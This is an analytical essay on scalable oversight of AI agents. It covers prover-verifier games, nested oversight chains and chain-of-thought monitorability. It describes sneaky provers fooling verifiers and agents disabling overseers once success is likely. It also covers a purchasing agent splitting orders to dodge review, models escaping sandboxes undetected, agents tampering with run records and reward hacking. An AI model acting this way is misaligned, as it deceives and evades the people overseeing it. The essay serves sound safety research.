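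This clarity reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the one trained only on correctness. The sneaky prover also got better at fooling people in a pilot study, but the ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. Training a prover to deceive a small verifier may therefore produce a model that deceives people, which a developer would have to keep contained.

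The reward also has to keep the verifier from judging solutions by their style. With one version, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics, and its robustness did not steadily improve. With the version that worked best, at the end of the first round a small classifier could tell almost perfectly which prover had written a solution, but in the last round it did no better than chance.

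*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the prover in two to try to avoid the loss of accuracy. A solver trains only to be correct. A translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer, while a sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. In the paper's test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right on its own and 56.9% after translation, while a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%.

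The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. The models were also small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also might not show how the solver reached its answer. This matters little for an arithmetic problem, which can be checked by any valid method, but it matters more if the overseer wants to know why an agent chose a plan.

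Bricman hoped that the overseer's lead might be provable, and for some tasks it may be. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, handwritten verifier questions a trained model about each answer. The method requires that no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) offers formal guarantees for a verifier that learns to check individual reasoning steps, even when the agent is still training or is actively hostile. These guarantees depend on a definition of a correct step, and nobody has a comparable definition of good advice or a safe plan.

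### How three of the league's claims hold up

An agent's lead can be reversed during training, so Bricman's claim that any such lead is irreversible is too strong there. In the main run by Kirchner and colleagues, each round ended only when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing to the verifier as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers then discarded the winning prover's weights and trained a better verifier on its solutions. The agent's temporary lead supplied the overseer's most useful examples.

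They could recover because the answer key showed which convincing solutions were wrong and the prover could only write solutions. Without a key, a developer might not notice that the agent had got ahead. An agent with internet access could do lasting damage before anyone restored an earlier version. Bricman considers rolling the agent back but worries that it might resist. So whether a lead can be reversed depends on whether anyone detects it in time and what the agent can reach before then.

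Bricman also argues that the agent and overseer would not collude, because the league is zero-sum and each can gain only what the other loses. But an overseer in a zero-sum game would benefit from rejecting good work. A useful game lets both sides do well when the agent produces good work and the overseer approves it, as in Anil and colleagues' game when the right answer is yes. Bricman's overseer also has the separate objective of accurately estimating what people would approve of.

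When training can reward the agent and the overseer at the same time, only correct labels prevent it from rewarding both for bad work, such as work with flaws that repeated checking never finds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that updating the overseer is not enough if the two models converge on a new and better-hidden form of reward hacking.

Even fully opposed rewards can spoil the overseer's training. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a generator was supposed to write answers containing invented claims, and a detector learned to spot them. When the generator was rewarded only for fooling the detector, it learned to leave the invented claims out. The training data still labelled these answers as hallucinations, so the detector learned from wrong labels. The researchers added checks that each answer was a hallucination, but the generator then turned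 to trivial answers and refusals, which needed a further penalty.

Bricman considers the disadvantage of using a league negligible because the overseer can keep improving, and so the agent can too. This argument addresses how capable the agent can eventually become but not how much computing the training needs, and Bricman accepts that the overseer needs a lot. In AlphaStar's league, nine of the twelve agents in training at any time existed only to find weaknesses, and each agent used 32 specialised chips for 44 days. The extra computing can be much less, as in *CoRe*, which trains only a small part of its reward model, so the extra updates take little computing compared with generating videos. But the 2024 prover-verifier game also lost enough accuracy to discourage a company from using it, and only small experiments suggest that this loss is avoidable.

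### Which standard the overseer learns

An overseer that beats its agent has learned some standard that the agent cannot yet meet by cheating, but it may not be the standard people had in mind. Critics of the oversight league objected that it requires aligning two systems instead of one. Bricman replied that people would supply a fixed set of good examples and the agent an endless series of increasingly subtle bad ones. Together these should narrow down what people want.

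However, many standards can fit the same examples. Suppose a company gives its overseer 500 transcripts of good customer service, in which every customer is both satisfied and correctly informed. The overseer could learn to reward either quality. If the agent's early replies are both rude and false, the overseer will correctly reject them whichever standard it has learned. The difference appears only when the agent satisfies a customer with a reassuring lie, and somebody then has to tell the overseer that the reply is bad.

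A GAN avoids this need by treating everything the generator makes as a bad example. For an overseer, that rule would penalise good work too. It would also hold the agent to the level of the human examples. A discriminator trained on human Go games, for instance, could recognise AlphaGo's excellent but odd moves as not human and score them low. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) partly solves this by adding a separate reward for verifiably correct answers, which again requires a way to check correctness. The discriminator then covers qualities nobody specified in advance, such as those that make human demonstrations good.

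Bricman was unsure whether pressure from the agent would push the overseer all the way to accurate human preferences, noting that GANs produce images close to real ones but still with visible flaws. In *CoRe*, videos generated with an updated reward model scored almost the same as real ones that people preferred, while with a fixed reward model the gap between the two sets of scores grew. But the researchers caution that a generated video can match a good video's score without matching its quality, especially if the reward model cannot tell videos apart well. They added a second training signal that compares the generated videos' features directly with those of the preferred ones. A developer training an overseer of plans or advice would similarly need examples that people have judged carefully and that did not come from the contest between the two models.

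## Crossing a wide gap in small steps

Adversarial training keeps a pair of models close in capability, but a developer may start with a wide gap. For example, the only model it trusts may be much less capable than the one it needs to supervise. The developer could then use a chain of models, starting with the trusted model overseeing one slightly more capable than itself. If that works, the developer trusts the second model and has it oversee a third, and so on up to the target model. Researchers call this bootstrapping or nested oversight.

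The chain resembles ALBA, Christiano's amplification loop, except that nothing amplifies the overseer between steps, so each overseer has to successfully oversee an agent slightly more capable than itself. Simultaneous training is like a chain with many tiny steps, because the two models improve through thousands of small updates.

### When extra steps help

Engels and colleagues worked out how many steps such a chain should have. They space the models evenly in general ability and use the ratings from their oversight games to predict the overseer's chance of winning at each step. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply:

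P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding a step narrows the gap at every other step, which raises each p, but it also multiplies the product by another number below 1.

Which effect is larger depends on how well an overseer does against an agent of equal general ability. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let D be the total gap, n the number of steps, and A the overseer's rating advantage over an agent of equal general ability. All the steps then have the same chance of success, and the formula becomes

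P(chain succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | Overseer has an 800-point advantage at equal ability | Overseer has no advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 0.03% |

With the 800-point advantage, a single step fails 9.1% of the time. Splitting it in two cuts the failure rate of each step to 3.1%, so the chain fails 6.0% of the time. With four steps, each fails 1.7% of the time, but the chain's failure rate rises to 6.8% because there are more steps. Without the advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, however small the gap. With four steps, it has to win all four and wins each one only 36% of the time.

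Small steps therefore help only where the overseer wins clearly at equal ability. For a 400-point gap, two steps beat one only if the overseer would win more than about 73% of games against an agent of equal general ability. At that threshold, the chain succeeds only 21% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that if the overseer has no advantage and the two slopes are equal, a single step is best for any gap. If the advantage is very large, the best number of steps for a gap of D points approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points.

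The benefit can be much larger when the gap is wide. If the gap is 1,500 points and the overseer's advantage is 1,000, a single step succeeds 5% of the time, while a chain of nine steps succeeds 93% of the time. But a chain doesn't help if the first overseer plays as well as the game allows, because a more capable overseer would do no better.

Success rates above 90% may still be too low. If a developer runs a new chain for each generation of models, and each chain succeeds 94% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed drops below half by the twelfth generation. For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed 99.9% of the time, which requires a rating lead of about 1,200 points. Engels and colleagues compare this with the US safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

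### Predictions for the four oversight games

Engels and colleagues applied the formula to the lines they had fitted for their four games. For a 400-point gap in general ability, and with the best number of steps for each game, they predict that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The judge in Debate chooses between two answers and would be right about half the time by guessing, while a player that acts at random in the other games almost never wins. All four predicted success rates are therefore poor, and they generally fall as the gap widens.

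The best number of steps varied with the game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, it grew with the gap. In these games, general ability raises the overseer's rating faster than the agent's, so the overseer's advantage is larger further up the chain.

In Backdoor Code, the agent's rating rises faster than the overseer's, so the overseer starts with an advantage but the agent has it at higher capability levels. An extra step can be worthwhile while the overseer has the advantage. After that, it only adds another game that the overseer will probably lose. Two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for wider gaps.

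The researchers measured single games between pairs of models and calculated the results for these chains without running them, so the predictions depend on the formula's assumptions as well as on the fitted lines.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors either accumulate or shrink. This could reverse the lesson of the worked example, so that more steps help even when the overseer has no advantage. Suppose an overseer with no advantage either wins every step or loses every step. The chain then succeeds as often as any single step does, which is 9.1% of the time with one step, 24% with two and 36% with four.

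Dependence between steps can also make a chain less reliable than the formula predicts. If a model passes with a slight flaw that nobody notices, it becomes the next overseer and may miss the same flaw in its own agent. Its chance of success is then lower than its rating suggests, because the rating comes from games in which the overseer was trying to do its job. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods do not handle such dependence well when they combine several estimates, such as how likely the next agent is to answer honestly. A developer could have a good estimate for every step and still not know how likely the whole chain is to succeed.

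The assumption that steps fail independently matters most for simultaneous training. Taken literally, the formula implies that such training will fail. An overseer with an 800-point advantage still loses 1% of games against an agent of equal ability, so a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 36% of the time, and the rate approaches zero as the number of steps grows. But small updates are not independent. Each one changes the two models only slightly, so an overseer that judges well before an update will almost certainly judge well after it.

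*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a system close to this limit. A student model learns from a teacher that also checks the training data. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so no single update changes the teacher much, and it picks up only improvements that last over many batches of data.

A more realistic count of the opportunities for failure is the number of times the agent learns something its overseer has not encountered before, such as a new way of hiding an error. Dividing the same training into smaller updates would not reduce that number, though it might give the overseer more time to adapt to each change.

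The formula also assumes that each step succeeds or fails completely, but in training a student can learn some of its teacher's errors and not others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) explains that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of its mathematical examples, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. A flawed overseer in the middle of a chain may therefore do little harm or a lot, and its average error isn't enough to predict how much.

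Finally, the formula leaves out the possibility that the developer notices a failed step and repeats it. Suppose an independent check catches 90% of failed steps without raising false alarms, and the developer repeats each step until the result passes. In the example where the overseer has no advantage, the chain would then succeed 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four, instead of 9.1%, 5.8% and 1.7%. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that do long business tasks. If each of ten activities is 95% reliable and errors pass along unnoticed, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time, but a check after each activity can reveal failures so that they can be repaired.

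This check has to use evidence the losing overseer did not have. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit for a series of judges that see only text. If each judge receives only what the previous one passes on, later judges never have more detailed information than the first. Adding judges can help only if the developer gives them new information, such as a record of the documents the agent retrieved.

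### Training models of increasing size in turn

Experiments on weak-to-strong training have tested whether supervision stays good along a chain in which a weak teacher trains a slightly stronger student, which then teaches the next. The students were not trying to get past an overseer, so the results are better evidence of how well knowledge passes along a chain than of how well the chain resists an opponent.

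Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. On chess puzzles, where students had recovered a smaller share of the performance gap as it widened, they placed two intermediate-sized models between the weakest teacher and the final student, replacing one large step with three smaller ones. The final students did better, especially the largest. Accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, whereas it had levelled off with direct training.

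In preliminary tests on their other tasks, the chain helped only a little with language questions and not at all with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues suggested a plausible reason: on those tasks, a wider gap had not reduced the share that students recovered, so smaller steps had no such loss to prevent. They concluded that a simple chain would not be enough to align models much more capable than their supervisors.

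Two studies in 2026 repeated the experiment with open models. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also used chess puzzles, starting from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights and ending with one of 14 billion. The largest model reached 39.1% accuracy through a plain chain and 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest. This agrees with the 2023 result, but the gain is small.

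The chain worked better when the researchers filtered the labels. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of its moves was correct, and the student learned only from the moves this network rated most likely to be correct. The first teacher solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of the labels the filter kept were correct. With filtering, the 14-billion-weight model reached 48.2% at the end of the chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model and 46.1% directly from the 8-billion-weight model.

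The same model reached only 40.0% when it trained on an equal number of correct labels. When the researchers kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for direct training but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct answers, accuracy barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from which puzzles the filter selected, not from the weak teacher's labels being better than correct ones. The filter also needed puzzles with known answers for its own training, so the more successful chain had help from ground truth, much like a chain with an outside check at each step.

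*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from a chain in mathematics. Its method is closer to reinforcement learning with an overseer. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher scores each token by comparing the probability it gives that token with the probability the student gives it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights on problems with known answers. That model then taught a larger one, whose best version taught the next larger one, and so on up to 14 billion weights.

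At the end of the chain, the largest model solved 76.8% of the test problems, compared with 77.7% when it learned directly from the smallest. All eight chains the researchers tried, across two versions of the method, did worse than direct training, and longer chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones. The reported shortfalls range from 0.5 to 2.7 points and come from single runs, so they are stronger evidence that the extra steps did not help than that they did harm.

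The intermediate models were better at mathematics than the first teacher but no better at teaching it. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the half-billion-weight model that had taught it. Yet a model with 3 billion weights learned slightly less from this student than from the original teacher. Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has something new to teach. The intermediate model had learned its new skill from the smallest one, and some of that skill may have been lost in that transfer.

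The same study gives a reason to doubt that a smaller gap is better in itself. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight student separately with two teachers that had similar scores. One was a fully trained 1.5-billion-weight model that scored 63.6%, and the other was a partly trained 3-billion-weight model that scored 66.0%. The student reached 77.5% with the smaller teacher and 73.8% with the larger one. By contrast, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that students improved more when their teachers were closer to them in size. But those teachers were also larger, so the students may have improved more because their teachers were more capable, not because the gap was smaller.

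Small steps may also have a benefit for oversight that accuracy does not measure. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) trained students on a weak teacher's judgments of which answers were harmless, while a second training signal rewarded helpfulness. The conflict between the two made the students misjudge some cases. The paper's "deception score" is the share of these mistakes made on cases that the student's underlying model could judge correctly but the teacher could not. The score was higher when the capability gap was wider. Placing one intermediate model between the teacher and a 7-billion-weight student lowered the score somewhat and raised accuracy.

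The name implies an intent to deceive, which the measurement cannot show. As a student becomes more capable, the area that it knows and its teacher does not gets larger, so more of its mistakes will fall there even if it has no tendency to deceive. The researchers found that the score grew faster than this area, which suggests that the area's growth is not the whole explanation but does not establish intent. The result still gives modest support for using intermediate overseers, since they know about some of the cases where the weakest teacher cannot tell that its student is wrong.

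## How the gap opens again

Thousands of small joint updates can keep an agent and its overseer close in capability, but only while both are learning, at similar speeds, from information that both can see. In real training runs, each of these conditions fails at some point. The first problem arises at the start, because neither model can do its job before pretraining.

### Before either model can do its job

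Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2022. Ideally an overseer would check the agent from the first update onward and correct bad aims before they took hold. Barnett described this as adding an oversight term to the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. If λ is the weight of that term:

total loss = task loss + λ × oversight loss

The oversight loss is high if the overseer finds signs of bad aims, either by inspecting the agent's internals or by giving it inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. By Barnett's count, all but two of the designs in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* include such a check. The check has to start early because an agent that has already learned to deceive may be able to hide the evidence.

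A network starts with random weights. At that point, a tool that looks for concepts inside the network will find none, and the network outputs random tokens whatever the input, so there is nothing to oversee. The network can't act as the overseer either, whether as a copy of the agent or as a second head. An overseer has to understand text and have some idea of what people find acceptable, and a model learns both in pretraining. Oversight therefore begins only after pretraining, a long phase that takes place without this kind of oversight. If the model comes out of pretraining with bad aims and the ability to conceal them, an overseer made from the same model could have the same aims.

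One reply is that pretraining may not produce dangerous aims. It rewards a model for predicting text that already exists, so the model gains nothing by influencing the world. As Barnett notes, a model can learn what people want without caring about it. By the same reasoning, it can learn what deception is without having any reason to deceive. Lasting aims seem more likely to form during reinforcement learning, when the model is rewarded for the results of its actions, and an overseer can be ready by then. Developers also now have earlier models that could examine saved copies of the new model throughout pretraining, so the lack of a capable overseer is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022.

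This reply is about aims, but pretraining also changes what a model can do unobserved. Findings from 2026 suggest that the better a model's pretraining, the more it can work out without writing down its reasoning. An agent could therefore finish pretraining with no bad aims and still be harder to oversee than its predecessor.

### Unequal training

After pretraining, developers usually give the agent far more reinforcement learning than its overseer. This alone can open a wide gap between two models that started out equally capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) compares models by an index of general capability and by their pretraining loss, which is lower for models that predict text better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 had much more reinforcement learning and scores 149 on the index, compared with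 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text considerably better than either, with a loss of about 0.876, but scores only 137. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses score 130, 133 and 140.

If a developer trained an agent to the level of o3 but left its overseer at the level of GPT-4o, the two would still look equal to anyone who compared only their pretraining.

The researcher Stephen McAleer has proposed giving overseers reinforcement learning on the same scale as agents. In a 2025 talk, *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, his colleague Noam Brown presented the idea for him and disagreed with parts of it. McAleer rejects two smaller-scale options. A small amount of alignment training at the end of a run might teach the agent to behave well only on tasks that look like alignment training. A small, trusted monitor might work for a time, but he expects agents to outsmart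 it eventually.

In McAleer's proposal, a generator produces cheating attempts meant to fool a grader, and the grader learns to tell cheating from honest work. Ground truth determines which of them was right. The finished grader then scores the agent throughout reinforcement learning and monitors it in use. For tasks without ground truth, McAleer would build methods such as debate into the training. Brown points out that a grader could become very robust where ground truth exists but remain unreliable elsewhere, so the developer would be relying on its skill carrying over to tasks without ground truth.

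The talk gives no figure for the extra computing that joint training needs, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose the agent's reinforcement learning takes 100 units of computing. Training a grader to the same extent takes another 100, and training the generator takes 100 more unless the agent fills that role. The total is then 200 or 300 units, so if the amount of computing is fixed, the agent gets only a half or a third of what it could have had. If an agent's ability rises by the same amount with each doubling of its computing, halving its computing loses the gain from one doubling. A company might accept that loss if its competitors did the same, but would find it harder to accept if they used all their computing to train their agents.

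One grader could score several agents, so the developer wouldn't have to train a separate grader for each. But the more agents a developer trains after finishing the grader, the more the grader resembles a frozen overseer.

A well-trained overseer may also cost more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their strong verifier was substantially more expensive than the weak one, and that this is partly why weak verifiers remain common. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging what robots do, found a similar pattern. The cheaper, earlier and more frequent a method's verdicts were, the weaker the evidence a high score gave that the robot had done its task.

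Brown disagrees with McAleer mainly in thinking that weaker models may be able to monitor stronger ones, because monitoring is the easier task. If he is right, an overseer needs only a fraction of its agent's training. The experiments with critics and weak judges support him for some tasks, but nobody has established what fraction would be enough for a frontier agent.

### Gains between two updates

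An overseer that trains in rounds falls behind the agent between rounds, even with equal computing power. How much this matters depends on how evenly the agent improves. Suppose the overseer leads by 200 Elo points just after a round and wins 76% of games. If the agent gains 20 points before the next round, the overseer's win rate falls to 74%, which does little harm. If the agent finds a new way to hide errors and gains 300 points, the win rate falls to 36%, and training reinforces the trick until the overseer learns to catch it.

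An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly while its ability rises smoothly. In his discussion with Alfour, Christiano described an agent that would profit from disabling its overseer but gets corrected if it tries and fails. Such an agent behaves well until it is likely to succeed, and then acts, so there are no failed attempts to warn anyone. If success is worth G to the agent, failure costs it L, and its chance of success is p, an attempt pays when

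p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

If the penalty for failure is nine times the reward for success, the agent will try only when its chance of success is above 90%. An agent whose chance rises from 88% to 91% between two updates will start trying, and its first attempt will probably work. A heavier penalty would raise the threshold, so the first attempt would come later but be even more likely to succeed.

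Christiano thought researchers could prepare for this by producing the same sudden change in a contained experiment, with a model too weak to do real damage. He expected such a demonstration to persuade the leading companies to slow down, though perhaps only briefly if nobody knew how to fix the problem. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade them at all. He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail in more complex settings.

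A developer can reduce the danger by scheduling overseer updates according to what the agent has learned. For example, it could pause the agent whenever the agent's success rate against the current overseer rises by more than a set amount. This protects only against gains that the developer measures. The developer may also have to correct rewards that an outdated overseer has already given. PEBBLE, a robot-training method that Wan and colleagues describe, rescores the robot's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the robot doesn't keep learning from the old scores.

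### Learning after release

Joint training normally ends when a developer releases the agent. The overseer stops learning at that point, so if the agent keeps learning in use, the capability gap can open again.

Some robots already learn this way. In Sirius, a human operator takes over when the robot struggles, and the robot later trains on the recorded corrections. Sirius-Fleet, a version for many robots, replaces constant human monitoring with a model that predicts failures and alerts a human. As the robots improve, the system adjusts its alert threshold so that it calls on humans less often.

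That is reasonable for a robot that picks up objects, because anyone can see whether it has dropped one. With an agent that writes reports or software, fewer recorded failures could also mean that its failures have become harder to notice. The rule would then reduce oversight when the agent needs more.

Wan and colleagues point out that a cheaper verifier is a worse substitute for human judgment the more its training data differs from what it later has to judge. An agent that learns while in use keeps increasing that difference. At first it behaves much as it did during joint training with the overseer, but after months of corrections and unfamiliar tasks it may not.

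The best reply is that the same corrections can train both models. HG-DAgger, a method for self-driving cars, already does something similar. When a human driver takes over, the correction becomes training data for the car, and the moment of the takeover helps set an alarm threshold, so the car can later flag similar situations. A developer of language-model agents could train the overseer on every correction before letting the agent learn from it. But people correct only the mistakes they notice, so neither model would learn from the mistakes people miss.

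A stricter developer could keep the agent's weights fixed after release and make all changes in new rounds of joint training. But an agent with tools could still learn between rounds by keeping notes.

### Tools and notes

Alfour argued that an agent can do things with the help of its surroundings that its network cannot do alone. A person with pencil and paper can multiply numbers too large to multiply in their head, and an agent that can take notes, run programs and search the internet gains much more. It may also store what it learns outside its weights, where tools for inspecting the network will not find it.

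Suppose a company's purchasing agent starts each day with no memory except a file of tips from earlier days. On Monday it notes that orders under $5,000 go through without review. On Wednesday it notes that suppliers are willing to split large orders. On Friday it reads both tips and splits a $20,000 order into five parts to save time. The agent never planned to avoid review, but it has learned from the file to get around the company's controls. An overseer that looked at one day at a time would see three sensible pieces of work.

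Christiano agreed in principle that an agent with a simple workspace can think in ways the network alone cannot. He also accepted that such a system could end up working deliberately and inventively to take power from people without anything inside the network representing that aim. But he objected to treating this as a separate reason why oversight must fail. If a well-supervised agent builds or joins a larger system that is hard to control, doing so is one of the agent's actions, and the supervisor can give it a low score. Oversight would fail only if the evaluation missed the consequences, the planner foresaw something the supervisor could not, or training had already failed to produce an agent whose actions people approve of. Each of these would be a fault in the oversight of the original agent.

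He also asked how the worry differed from one about people, who do more and more of their thinking with computers. Alfour replied that it was the same kind of worry, but that AI would take it to an extreme. An AI system might make a discovery that changed it as much as language changed human beings, and its aims could shift quickly as a result. Christiano broadly agreed that human feedback, adversarial training and inspecting a network's internals would not help with that.

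Christiano's objection works well when the risk lies in a single decision, such as a plan to hand part of a job to other agents. It works less well in the purchasing example, where each day's work is harmless but the combination is harmful. There, the overseer needs the whole file and a record of what the agent did with it. In Christiano's two-headed design, the supervisor would see every note the planner reads, but someone would still have to ask it about the notes' combined effect, which becomes harder to judge as the file grows from three tips to thousands.

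### Reasoning that the overseer cannot see

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and many monitors rely on reading it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this text is becoming less informative.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to warn that AI systems might become harder to monitor and investigate. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Both reports come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system, and summarises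 three kinds of test.

The first test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had reached only about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but a nearly sevenfold jump could leave an overseer behind if it came between updates.

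The second test asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to omit the content, the test doesn't measure how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

In the third, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored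 32%. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated series of actions.

Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. But they were open about this in their written reasoning, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning. Visible reasoning is therefore still useful, and AISI expects monitoring to work best where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

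In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes. As proxies for monitorability, they tracked how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Unwritten reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity expresses pretraining loss as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Some changes to the network's design also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over what the written reasoning shows. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

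As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had reported the more reassuring finding that leading models had very little control over their written reasoning. In the open-weight models it examined, larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with further training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. The November study suggests that developers cannot count on further training to reduce this control.

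The link with pretraining has some independent support. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models.

The role of network design is less clear. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing each token. A model with 48 layers and four loops does the work of 192 layers, and all of it is invisible in the text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether more loops hide more reasoning. They gave models questions with the correct answer included as a user's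 guess, told them not to mention the guess, and had a monitor look for signs that they had relied on it. The score is

monitorability = (share of correct answers where the monitor sees reliance on the guess) / (smallest share that the guess can account for), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it. The guess then accounts for at least half of the model's correct answers. If the monitor detects reliance on the guess in 30% of all the correct answers given with it, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

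When the researchers doubled the loops from four to eight in a model with 1.4 billion weights, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Its scores on the other five tasks did not fall similarly. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. More loops can therefore hide reasoning on some tasks, but this study gives no reason to think looping explains the whole change in a model as large as Astra.

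Simultaneous training does not solve this problem, because an overseer as capable as the agent can still lose evidence. Suppose a developer builds both from the same pretrained model, then rebuilds them from a new version that predicts text better. Both gain the same general ability, but the agent now writes down less of what led to each action. The information gap widens even though the capability gap stays at zero. If honest and dishonest agents leave the same written record, Xu's limit applies, and no overseer that sees only that record can tell them apart better than chance. An overseer with access to the agent's internals, like the supervisor in the two-headed design, depends less on the text.

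Penalising an agent during training for what a monitor finds can teach it to show less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an alternative that uses neither a monitor nor labels. The method adds a training stage that rewards written reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about that output. If a reader considers four answers equally likely beforehand and is sure of one after reading the reasoning, the reasoning has supplied two bits of information.

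The extra training improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance through training to keep it short or training against a monitor. In models without such changes, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. This is the most promising reply so far. However, reasoning can reveal what an agent will do without revealing why, so an agent with a high monitorability score could still have a hidden motive.

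### Signs of a growing gap

The best-tested sign of a growing gap is a score that keeps rising under the training overseer but not under independent judges. Checking for this can be expensive, since the panel of judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used needed three calls to leading models for each criterion in each answer at every check. Their cheaper signal, based on how much the agent's answers depend on seeing the rubric, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores within each run. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other, so it is a good reference but not ground truth. Judges from different companies can also share blind spots, and their scores would then rise along with the overseer's.

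A more active test is to attack the overseer. Wan and colleagues list three ways researchers check a verifier: comparing it with human labels, measuring how well the agents it trains perform, and testing how well it resists reward hacking. Agreement with a fixed set of labels can stay flat while an agent learns to exploit the overseer, as happened in the *Cooper* experiment. The developer could instead train fresh attackers against each version of the overseer, as Kirchner and colleagues did, and record how many steps they need to exploit it. If that number falls from one round to the next, the overseer is falling behind.

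Planted flaws give a simpler measure. Suppose the current agent hides errors in 100 pieces of work each month, and the overseer catches 90 of them one month and 80 the next. If the overseer's skill had not changed, a fall this large would happen by chance only about one time in 40. A fall from 90 to 87 could easily be chance, so detecting a slow decline takes many more tests or several months of results.

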